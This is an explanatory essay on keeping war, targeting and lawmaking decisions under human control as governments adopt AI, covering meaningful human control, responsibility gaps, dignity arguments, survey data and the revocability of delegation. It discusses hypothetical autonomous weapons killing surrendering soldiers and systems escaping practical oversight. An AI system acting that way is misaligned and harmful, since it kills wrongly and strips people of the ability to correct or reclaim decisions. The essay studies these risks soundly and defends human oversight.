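# Regulating AI to keep political and military decisions under human control

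## What it means for people to keep control of collective decisions

Some decisions, such as going to war, choosing what to bomb and making law, bind a whole society. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make and carry out these decisions, and legislators and diplomats have begun to write rules to keep people in charge. The rules use a few terms, such as human control, human judgment, oversight and accountability, that sound similar but imply rather different requirements.

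In an imaginary case, a cabinet of twelve ministers must decide whether to authorise a strike on a convoy across the border. The convoy will reach a town in forty minutes. A decision-support system (software that recommends, ranks or summarises options while a human formally decides) has analysed satellite images and intercepted calls. It recommends the strike and estimates a 91 per cent chance that the trucks carry missiles. Erskine and Miller, introducing a 2024 collection of articles on AI and the resort to force, describe such decision support as one of two direct ways for AI to enter decisions about war. The other is automated self-defence, in which a system would begin the response itself.

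### Whose decision it is

The cabinet may decide about the convoy because it acts for a people. Article 1 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966, in force since 1976) gives all peoples the right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status". Article 25 gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, "directly or through freely chosen representatives", and to vote at genuine periodic elections. Together, these articles give roughly the meaning of collective self-determination used here, which is a people's standing to decide its own political affairs, directly or through representatives it can remove.

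The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets Article 25 of the covenant in *General Comment No. 25 (57)* (1996). The comment explains that the right to self-determination belongs to peoples, while the right to participate in public affairs belongs to individuals, who can bring their own claims under a separate protocol. It defines "public affairs" broadly, as the exercise of legislative, executive and administrative power at every level from the local to the international, which plainly includes a strike across a border.

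In the comment, the Committee considers it implicit that when citizens take part through representatives, those representatives "do in fact exercise governmental power" and answer for it through elections. Reading this as a rule against rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations stretches the text, which doesn't address software, but the extension seems natural. If the twelve ministers approve whatever the system recommends, voters can still remove them, but that won't change who or what picks the targets.

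### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Moral agency is the capacity to understand reasons for and against an act, to act on them, and to deserve praise or blame for it. A moral agent may still behave very badly. Few people regard small children as moral agents, although children can act. Erskine (2024) argues in *AI and the future of IR*, a study of agency in international relations, that states are moral agents. A state has procedures for deliberating, can commit itself to a policy that some or all of its members would not have chosen individually, and can revise its own rules after a failure. If ministers order a military strike, it is therefore an act of the state as well as of the ministers, and Erskine holds that blaming only the state or only the ministers is incomplete.

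Erskine denied that any AI system of the time qualified as something people could sensibly blame. To qualify, a system would need what she calls "reflexive autonomy", meaning that it could evaluate and revise the code that guides it and act on reasons of its own. The United States Navy describes its Phalanx gun as "autonomously" finding, tracking and engaging targets, but Erskine regards this as autonomy in a very weak sense. She offered her denial as a judgment about existing machines, to be revisited as they develop, and they have developed a great deal since. People could sensibly blame a machine that passed her test, but it would still not be anybody's representative.

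Responsibility can be forward-looking, as a duty to see that something goes right, or backward-looking, as blame for what went wrong. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides the backward-looking kind further, using a story from Baum and others. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant called April because an accredited hiring system recommended rejecting her. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it and no way to see its reasoning. He formally made the decision, but he did not know that he was discriminating, so it seems unfair to blame him. He also cannot explain why April was rejected, and the rejection shows nothing about his own values. In effect, he only passed on the system's decision. The story would need few other changes if Herbert were the defence minister and April were the convoy.

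Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to others who can impose consequences. A cabinet, for example, is accountable to a parliament that can dismiss it and, less often, to voters at elections. Philosophers often distinguish having to explain a decision from being a fit target of blame for it. Kozlovski calls the first "answerability" and only the second "accountability".

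Legal liability is exposure to consequences that a court can impose, such as damages or prison, and it need not match moral blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that strict liability requires little more than a causal link between a person and a harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If the trucks turn out to have carried wedding guests, a court might order compensation and voters might remove the government, but a prosecutor might still find no minister with the knowledge that a crime requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly hold any human responsible. They warn against closing it by decree, because legal responsibility without the matching control may be unfair and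 hard to enforce.

### The scale of human involvement

Discussions of AI and control usually begin by asking whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop". A human is in the loop if nothing happens without their approval, which would be the case if the ministers in the cabinet had to vote before each strike. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself but they supervise it and can stop it. For example, the system might order strikes while a duty minister has ten minutes to veto each one. A human is out of the loop if they only set the system going, as the cabinet would be if it switched the system on in the morning and read about the results in the evening.

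Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a person in the loop has a different role from a person on the loop, not just more control. The process can't produce an output without the person in the loop, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. On their account, oversight belongs to the second position, and a person in the loop who just rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight. A duty minister who has a veto, is well informed and tends to be suspicious may therefore have more control over a decision than twelve colleagues who vote on it.

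The scale records where a human stands but not what they know, how much time they have or whether they think for themselves. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that requiring an operator's presence in the "kill chain" is too loose, because operators typically get limited information and little time, and the way a system presents its findings can bias them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is another problem. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises a distinction by Baum and Laux that seems especially apt for a cabinet. The overseer and the system may form their judgments independently, or the overseer's judgment may consist partly of the system's own representations. If the ministers got everything they know about the convoy through the system, their vote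 gives its conclusion more authority but adds hardly any evidence for it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes a better test of the quality of oversight from Sterz and colleagues: an overseer is effective only with "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions". The ministers have causal power, since they can refuse. Their epistemic access depends on what they can find out about the system and about the consequences of refusing. Self-control means acting autonomously and staying attentive, which is hard at three in the morning. Their intentions are not fitting if they mainly want cover for a choice already made. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, adds time for "meaningful human deliberation" as a precondition of control and lists the faster pace of machine-assisted decisions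 as a threat to it.

The bottom of the scale is misleading too. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, study systems that take long chains of small actions, where approving each one would defeat the purpose of delegating. They propose that a human set the terms beforehand: what the system is for, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it has to hand the matter back. Afterwards, the human inspects the record and revises the terms. A cabinet that did this well would still exercise a fair amount of control despite being absent at the moment of action, but it would sit at the same point on the scale as a cabinet that switched the system on with its default settings.

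### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into use largely because people were dissatisfied with the idea of a human "in the loop". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. From there it entered United Nations talks on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The phrase has no universally accepted definition, but a workable one is control in which a person understands the system and its setting, can change the outcome, and bears responsibility for it.

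Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most developed account of human control. They start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an act if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. They then count the machine as part of that process, which gives two necessary conditions for human control.

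They call the first condition tracking. A system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow a precise sense of "respond" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which concerns what would happen if things were different. Across a wide range of conditions, the system would report missiles if the trucks carried them, but not if the trucks carried flour. A good score in testing does not establish this. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. The cabinet's system may likewise have learned that convoys on this road at night tend to carry missiles, and be right most of the time without responding to the cargo. Its recommendations must also match the ministers' reasons. If the ministers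 would refuse to strike a convoy with refugees in it, the recommendation has to change when refugees appear.

One difficulty in keeping control of collective decisions is that a system can respond to the immediate reasons for an act while missing the broader ones. Baum and colleagues imagine a software secretary that declines each meeting on sensible grounds, but over a week turns away mostly students, whom its owner is committed to mentoring. Similarly, a series of military strikes could each be defensible but together amount to a war that nobody voted for.

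The other difficulty is that reasons sometimes do not settle the matter. Kozlovski borrows Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither is better but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The same could be true of a choice between striking now and waiting for surer evidence. If an AI system still recommends one option, it has chosen by some rule of its own or its makers'. This seems to be exactly the kind of choice for which people elect governments. Kozlovski shows that existing proposals for tracking do not deal with such cases, and leaves the remedy to later work.

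Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. This understanding can come before the act, as with a drunk driver who may no longer be able to control the car but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

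Tracing holds in the cabinet if, say, the defence minister has studied the test results, knows that the system does badly with mixed convoys, and knows that she will be responsible for any mistake. It can fail without bad faith if the engineers know the system's weaknesses but assume that politicians are responsible for its use, while the politicians accept that responsibility but overestimate the system. No single person then both understands the system and accepts responsibility for using it. This could easily be the normal case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law of armed conflict in that particular place, the chance of enemy tampering, and whether staff could switch it off at once. They doubt that commanders can manage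 this without much better training. A minister of agriculture with a vote in cabinet starts with less relevant knowledge than a commander.

Meaningful human control does not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, satisfies both conditions on this account and is therefore culpable.

Some military writers think the idea of human control is too confining. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object that it assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who micromanage them. They would model the relationship on command, in which a leader states the intent, sets the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates with the execution. The objection has more force against anyone who wants a human to initiate every attack than against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who allow any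 number of layers between the person and the effect. "Command" is probably the better word for what a cabinet does, since ministers don't operate weapons themselves.

### Four things a law can demand

To establish meaningful human control, a legislature has to require something specific of someone. Its main options are to require that a human make the decision, be able to stop the system, be able to explain the decision, or be accountable for it. Statutes and speeches conflate these requirements, but any one of them can be met without the other three.

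| The law demands that a human… | A case that meets this demand and no other |
|---|---|
| decides | The cabinet votes for the strike. The missile cannot turn back after launch, the system gives no grounds for its recommendation, and an emergency law bars parliament and the courts from questioning ministers. |
| can stop the system | An air-defence system opens fire by itself. A duty officer holds an abort key, but she did not choose the target, cannot see why the system chose it, and owes nobody an account. |
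| can explain the decision | An analyst works out from the logs why the system fired. She had no vote and no abort key, and she faces no consequences for the strike. |
| answers for it | A statute makes the defence minister answerable for every strike. She hears of this one on the news, had no means of stopping it, cannot say why it happened, and resigns. |

The last case may be scapegoating, but Baum and colleagues defend a version that is harder to dismiss, which they call strict moral answerability. On their view, the person who deploys a system must answer for what it does regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The argument depends on that opportunity, so a minister who set the system's limits, or could have refused to deploy it, has much more to answer for than one who inherited it last week with no power to change it. Where the opportunity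 is real, this demand may also help to meet the others, since someone who expects to answer for a strike has good reason to insist on an abort key and a readable log.

When Parliament demands an explanation for the strike, it may want to know why the system recommended it or why the ministers accepted the recommendation. Ministers can answer the second question without access to the software, though "the system advised it" would be a poor answer even if true. That second question is arguably the more important one for holding a government to account.

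None of the four demands ensures tracking, because tracking depends on the machine and the setting in which it is used. Twelve attentive and fully accountable ministers can still receive advice from a system that has learned the wrong thing, such as roads at night. To ensure tracking, a law needs to require tests and someone competent to interpret the results.

### Why one human is not a people

Suppose that a president alone commands a system that does exactly what he wants and responds to his reasons. He understands it thoroughly and knows that the world will blame him for what it does. He makes the decisions, can stop the system and can explain his actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have to call this meaningful human control, because their account requires only that the system respond to the reasons of some relevant human and that at least one human understand it. Although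 this is not a flaw in a theory of responsibility for weapons, the country's citizens still have no control. More obedient machines would make their position worse, because the president would depend on fewer people who might refuse to cooperate.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) quotes a stricter requirement from democratic theory, the philosopher Philip Pettit's "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share". The UN Human Rights Committee gives this requirement some legal substance: representatives exercise only the powers the constitution allots to them, elections are held at intervals that are not unduly long, and the press can comment on public issues without censorship. A secret strike based on secret advice strains all of this even if every minister behaves impeccably, because voters cannot punish a decision they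 never hear about.

Conversely, a parliament might authorise an automated missile defence by public statute, set its limits, read a yearly report on it and keep the power to repeal the statute. No human would approve each interception, but the people's representatives would have chosen the arrangement and could end it. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) takes the stricter view that algorithms should assist political decision-makers and never replace them, because in a democracy the final decision rests with the people. Letting a system shoot down incoming missiles under rules parliament wrote may be compatible with this view. Letting the same system choose when to retaliate would be much harder to reconcile with it, and at some point between the two, the representatives would no longer "in fact" be exercising the power voters gave them.

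## Arguments for and against reserving these decisions to humans

Keeping a human in charge has drawbacks. People are slower than software, they get tired and frightened, and they are less accurate at a growing number of tasks. Anyone who wants to reserve decisions about killing or governing to humans therefore needs a reason. Some reasons would no longer apply if machines became good enough, while others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. The difference should matter to legislators because a rule based on the failings of present machines will need revising as those failings go away.

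### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument starts from the ordinary principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, illustrates it with a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Control passes from the maker to the user because the user can learn what the device will do from its operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge.

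Machines that keep learning after they are sold disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, since the lift had changed its own settings in use. There was also no bug to fix, because a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. Societies often spread the cost of blameless accidents through insurance or taxes, which seems good enough for a missed meeting.

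It seems much less adequate for a massacre. In the central example of Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow argues as follows:

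1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, nobody can fairly bear that responsibility: not its programmers, not the officer who sent it, and not the weapon.
3. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise on grounds of respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits. Sparrow allows for accidents, so the premise condemns only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

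The second premise needs more argument, so Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the officer who launched the weapon, or the weapon itself could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, blaming them for what it does after learning from experience would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer. An artillery officer answers for shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell doesn't choose where to land. Finally, he argues that the weapon could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that could move other people to pity or remorse. A machine with that capacity would be a person, so sending it into battle in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk of death.

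Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame. The comparison is a good one, and it shows how narrow the argument is. Sparrow exempted the autonomous weapons of 2007, which he thought comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer who fires it remains responsible. The second premise applies only to weapons that make their own choices in some stronger sense, which he left "somewhat mysterious". Machines have become far more capable since he wrote, but it would still be difficult to draft a statute that depended on whether a particular drone really chooses.

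### Whether commanders can always answer

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the claim that the officer lacks control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in every relevantly similar situation, and without which it would not occur in any of them. He considers a drone ordered to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, which mistakes surrendering soldiers for such targets and kills them. The commander did not control whether these soldiers died, because in some very similar situations the drone would have recognised the surrender. But she did control whether anyone in the region was at risk of such a mistake, because there would have been no risk if she had withheld the order. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to ground her responsibility in part.

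He limits the claim to commanders who really could have chosen not to deploy the weapon, and he discusses only control, not what the commander knew. Both limits matter in practice. A commander who did not know how often the drone misreads a surrender is in much the same position as Herbert, the personnel executive who had good grounds to trust a biased hiring system. So the reply works best when somebody has tested the weapon and told the commander the results, which a law can require.

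Even then, nobody answers for the killing itself when a machine massacres prisoners. A human soldier who did the same would answer for murder, and the commander might answer for poor supervision. With a machine, only the commander is left, and she answers for having taken a risk. The victims' relatives still get a name and an explanation, which is better than the outcome Sparrow feared.

Military writers tend to have little patience with these arguments. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, holds that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice and is never inherent in the technology. His model of responsibility is a US Navy captain whose ship collides with another vessel while she is asleep in her cabin. The navy relieves her of command anyway, because she was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler also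 gives little weight to the objection that AI is opaque, since human decisions under stress have always been opaque and a machine's logs may give investigators better evidence than a frightened lieutenant's memory. He worries more about what he calls a "moral car wash", in which layers of software and confidence scores let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not really theirs.

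The captain's case shows that institutions can hold someone accountable without proving personal fault, but it does not fully answer Sparrow's complaint, which was about fairness. Champagne and Tonkens offer a possible answer in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the machines in advance. Holding people to a burden they knowingly accepted is hardly unfair, and the captain arguably accepted hers when she took command. The fairness of the arrangement depends largely on whether the person could have declined and whether she has any power over what the machines do. Without that power, she is in the same position as the minister in the earlier table, who hears of the strike on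 the news and resigns.

States can also be held responsible when their weapons kill the wrong people. If Erskine is right that states are moral agents, a state can admit wrongdoing, compensate families and change its rules, whether or not any officer was to blame. But no court can imprison a state, and taxpayers pay the compensation. Legal scholars have looked for ways to hold individuals responsible under existing law, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses Neha Jain's survey of the available doctrines.

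The responsibility gap looks like a weak reason for a permanent ban but a fairly strong reason for conditions on use. Legislatures and armies can close most of the gap by testing weapons, informing commanders, letting them refuse to use the weapons, and naming in advance who will be held responsible.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns and Peter Asaro would object even to a statute that did all of this. Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines lack morality and mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over humans. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, had argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether it is justified. Both argue, roughly, that a decision to kill respects the victim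 only if whoever makes it can grasp what a life is worth, and that no machine can. On this view, a machine that decides to kill someone wrongs that person, even if a human soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

One objection to the dignity argument is that bombs and mines do not grasp the value of a life either. Sparrow accepts the comparison with mines, but he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong too, partly because nobody takes responsibility for who is killed and who isn't. Ordinary bombs are a harder case. Defenders of the argument can answer that a bomb decides nothing, and that the person who aims it can grasp the value of the lives at stake.

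Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and respect* (2016), claiming that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. A response in the same journal, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the distinction "illusory". This seems right about much of ordinary warfare. A gunner who shells a map square at night knows nothing about the individual soldiers in it, and nobody weighs their lives individually. If that is compatible with their dignity, it is hard to see why a machine that at least detects them would be worse.

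The argument is stronger where a human would have looked at a particular person, because that human could choose to do less than the rules allow. The law of war generally permits a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant but does not oblige him to. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he chose not to shoot a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. A machine that applied the law perfectly would shoot that man, unless its makers had programmed it not to. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, draws on the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, who points out that humans can feel pity and show mercy even to an enemy.

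The dignity argument cannot easily outweigh a large number of lives saved. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as human soldiers did, banning them on grounds of dignity would mean that some people died so that a human could make the decision. Some philosophers accept such consequences because they think it is wrong to violate one person's rights even to save several others. But many civilians in a war zone would presumably prefer the lower risk of being killed.

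### What the work does to the operator

Schwarz is concerned with how AI targeting systems affect their operators. She draws on Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory of free will also underlies the tracking and tracing conditions. To take moral responsibility, people must see themselves as moral agents, know enough about what they are doing, and own the process by which they decide. Schwarz argues that this takes time and understanding, that these systems leave operators with too little of either, and that the capacity for moral judgment may atrophy as a result. If so, a law that merely requires a human in the loop will not preserve the abilities that made the human's role worth keeping.

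Schwarz draws on cognitive psychology to explain how this happens. People use slow, deliberate reasoning for weighty decisions and quick, automatic reasoning for routine ones, and fast interaction with computers favours the quick kind, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. The US Army's ATLAS programme, for example, aimed to let the crews of ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. The software lists "objects of interest", and a crew member chooses from them. The crew might learn from experience when to distrust the list, but Schwarz notes that such systems need frequent updates, so the crew may never learn to predict the system's behaviour reliably.

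She also compares taking advice from a machine with taking orders from a person. An operator usually knows something about her commander's background, training and prejudices. If he orders a strike that seems to reflect a prejudice against people with darker skin, she may know enough to challenge it. A system can have a similar bias because of the data its makers used, but nothing on the screen shows it.

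The evidence for this argument is uneven. Studies have repeatedly found automation bias, and a later section covers experiments on human oversight. The lasting loss of moral skill is more of a prediction. Schwarz presents it as a risk and cites no research that followed operators over years. Filler shares the worry, citing the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that moral judgment needs practice. But he also reports that drone operators who watch people for long periods in high definition often feel a kind of intimacy with them, and that remote systems can allow more time for checking. This suggests that the damage comes mainly from haste and from interfaces that discourage questions. A law could address both, for instance by requiring a minimum time for review or regular practice without the system.

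### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks that the burden of proof lies with those who would reserve these decisions to humans. He argues at length in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that human soldiers commit war crimes partly out of fear, anger and the wish for revenge, emotions that a robot need not have. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure that a person is armed. If robots one day obey international humanitarian law more reliably than soldiers do, refusing to use them will lead to more civilian deaths. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. He thought that robots could eventually do better, though he did not claim that they would be perfect.

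Filler concedes that a commander who rejects a more precise AI-enabled option in favour of a slower and less discriminating human process accepts avoidable deaths "for the sake of moral safety". But he thinks people who regard machines as morally superior are mistaking consistency for morality. A system that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile may flag the same behaviour in the countryside, where it is normal for farmers, and kill the wrong people while working exactly as specified.

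Filler's example is a point about testing, and Arkin could accept it. Arkin's argument depends on the machine unlawfully killing civilians less often than human soldiers do, which is a matter of evidence. Someone would have to establish how often soldiers do this in a given type of engagement, and armies have little incentive to publish that figure. The machine would then have to do better in the same type of engagement, including in places unlike those in its training data and against enemies who are trying to fool it. People who sell or buy the weapon should not do the counting.

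Some judgments the law requires cannot be checked against a known right answer. Investigators can often find out after an attack whether a person who was killed was a combatant or a civilian, so they can check whether the duty to distinguish between the two was met. But the duty to avoid disproportionate harm requires weighing expected civilian deaths against expected military advantage, and no later discovery shows how much weight each should have had. A machine could match the judgments of experienced officers, but that would not show that those judgments were correct.

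Total civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Sparrow writes that militaries are interested in uncrewed combat aircraft mainly because they avoid friendly casualties and are supposed to be cheaper than the aircraft they replace. Both advantages make it easier to order a strike. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths per strike but armies carried out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin's argument therefore needs evidence about how governments behave once they have such weapons, which weapons tests cannot provide.

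Most of the benefits Arkin describes do not require a machine to decide to kill. A system that can block or delay a soldier's shot, but cannot fire on its own, would also counteract panic and revenge. It would lose the advantage of a robot that can risk waiting before it fires, and it would help little in combat too fast for humans. Still, anyone who uses Arkin's argument against a ban has to show that autonomous weapons save lives compared with soldiers using such a system, not just compared with unaided soldiers.

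### Public opinion in nine countries

The intuition behind the dignity argument is widespread. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The survey ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany.

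Respondents also rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, which varied in how lethal and how automated they were. In every country, they gave the lowest average rating to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, but that rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89), and it reached 5.06 in Taiwan. Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes scored between 5.04 and 5.50.

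Taken at face value, this means that Germans on average agreed strongly with the principle but gave a slightly favourable rating, 4.15, to a weapon that appears to violate it. Perhaps some respondents thought that a defensive system set up by humans was still under human control. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that principled objections would count for more against an offensive weapon. The averages also leave out people who felt unable to judge. The share who said so about all six uses ranged from 7 per cent in China to 29 per cent in France. People with principled objections were more likely to give no rating, so the figures may overstate support.

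The best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society in general. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together, though it lowered support for the fully autonomous weapon. These findings suggest that some electorates might authorise such weapons if their governments asked, but they do not settle whether the weapons are right.

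### Rule by algorithm

Arguments about political decisions concern the citizens who must obey them, rather than enemies who suffer them. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. The threat, as he sees it, is that citizens will live under decisions whose reasons they cannot follow. His argument is roughly this:

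1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can take part in the process and understand the reasons for the outcome.
2. Governments are relying more and more on algorithms that leave little room for either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even when the decisions are good ones.

Danaher worries mainly about opacity, where a system's reasoning is too complex for people to follow even after the government publishes the code and data. He distinguishes this from secrecy, which publication can fix. He considers both resisting opaque systems and adapting to them, for example by improving people's ability to understand them, but he is not optimistic about either.

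One objection to Danaher's premise is that voters already live under decisions they can't follow. Few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, for example. But other economists can, and ordinary citizens benefit when those economists tell journalists and members of parliament that they think the bank is wrong. The premise is more plausible if it requires only that somebody independent can follow the reasons for a decision and contest them in public. Danaher's objection would then not apply to a system that met this condition, but it would still apply to one that no human expert could follow, however well it performed.

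David Estlund's objection to rule by the wise, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), would apply even to a perfectly transparent AI system. Estlund is willing to grant that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than the rest which these are, but he denies that it follows that those people should rule. A doctor may know better than her patient which operation he needs, but that does not entitle her to operate on him against his will. On Estlund's view, political authority has to be justifiable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

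Estlund shows that competence alone does not confer authority, and this applies to software as much as to wise people. The problem may even be worse for software, since citizens would have to agree on which company's system counted as wise and on who had chosen its aims. But Estlund's argument leaves open whether a competent system could acquire authority in some other way.

The case for letting AI make these decisions rests mainly on outcomes. Governments exist partly to prevent deaths, poverty and pointless wars. If a system reliably did this better than ministers, insisting on ministers would harm the people they are supposed to serve. Estlund's own defence of democracy relies partly on its tendency to produce decent decisions, so he cannot dismiss this argument. Showing that a system does better may be easy where people agree on the aim and the results come quickly, as with flood warnings.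 It is harder when a cabinet chooses between war and a bad peace, because people disagree about the aim and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

A natural compromise is to let the system advise and leave the decision to humans. This would keep much of the benefit for most political decisions, since they rarely have to be made in seconds. But it also makes Schwarz's argument relevant to politics, because ministers who accept good advice for ten years may lose the habit and the staff they would need to reject advice later.

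### Whether a people may delegate, and take it back

One argument for letting machines make some of these decisions appeals to self-determination. A people has the right to decide its own political affairs, including how it makes decisions. If it freely chooses to let a machine make some of them, a rule against this would restrict the same right the rule is meant to protect. Parliaments already delegate interest rates to central banks and the running of military campaigns to generals, and few people think this ends democracy.

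A first test of this is what happens when the people change their mind. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that he be free not to be free. The argument is stronger for a people, whose membership changes all the time. A person who gives up his freedom binds only himself, but voters who permanently hand power to a machine also bind their grandchildren, who have the same right of self-determination and never agreed. Article 25 of the covenant supports the same conclusion, since regular elections would have little purpose if the winners could not take back what their predecessors gave away.

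Constitutions and treaties also bind later generations, but most can be amended or left, even if doing so is slow and difficult. The United Kingdom, for example, took almost four years after its referendum to leave the European Union. Where a constitution forbids changes to certain articles, human judges still interpret them, and later generations replace those judges when they retire. There are also good reasons to make withdrawal difficult. A central bank would be of little use if the government could overrule it the week before an election. So the requirement should be that later majorities can take back power given to AI within some reasonable time, even if they have to wait.

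A parliament can keep the legal right to take back a decision it has delegated to AI and still find it hard to do so in practice. It might hand the defence of its border to an autonomous system, and a new majority might repeal the statute fifteen years later. By then, the officers who knew how to do the job would have retired, parliament would get most of its information about the threat from the system it wants to replace, and a private company might own the software and the spare parts. Sparrow predicted that once one country could deploy weapons without human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow. If the neighbouring country had a similar system that reacts in seconds, repeal would mean accepting a military disadvantage, perhaps a serious one. Matthias wrote in 2004 that giving up learning machines was "not a realistic option". If that is true of a particular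 machine, the power to repeal the law behind it gives parliament very little control in practice.

Parliaments that delegate decisions to an AI system can prepare to take them back. They can make the authority expire after a few years unless they renew it, so that doing nothing returns the power to humans. They can pay for a second source of information that does not pass through the system, and for enough trained people to take over. They can also insist on owning whatever they need to run the system or switch it off. Whether soldiers and officials would obey parliament in a dispute is a separate and harder problem. The only convincing test of these arrangements is to use them, for example by running a border without the system for a few weeks each year and seeing what goes wrong.

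Some decisions need a stricter rule, that a human must approve them first, because revoking a system's authority does not undo what it has already done. A parliament that dislikes the fuel duty a machine has set can change the rate the next year, but it cannot undo a war the machine has started. Without prior human approval, the people have no say over such a decision, even if they can revoke the machine's authority both in law and in practice.

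## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

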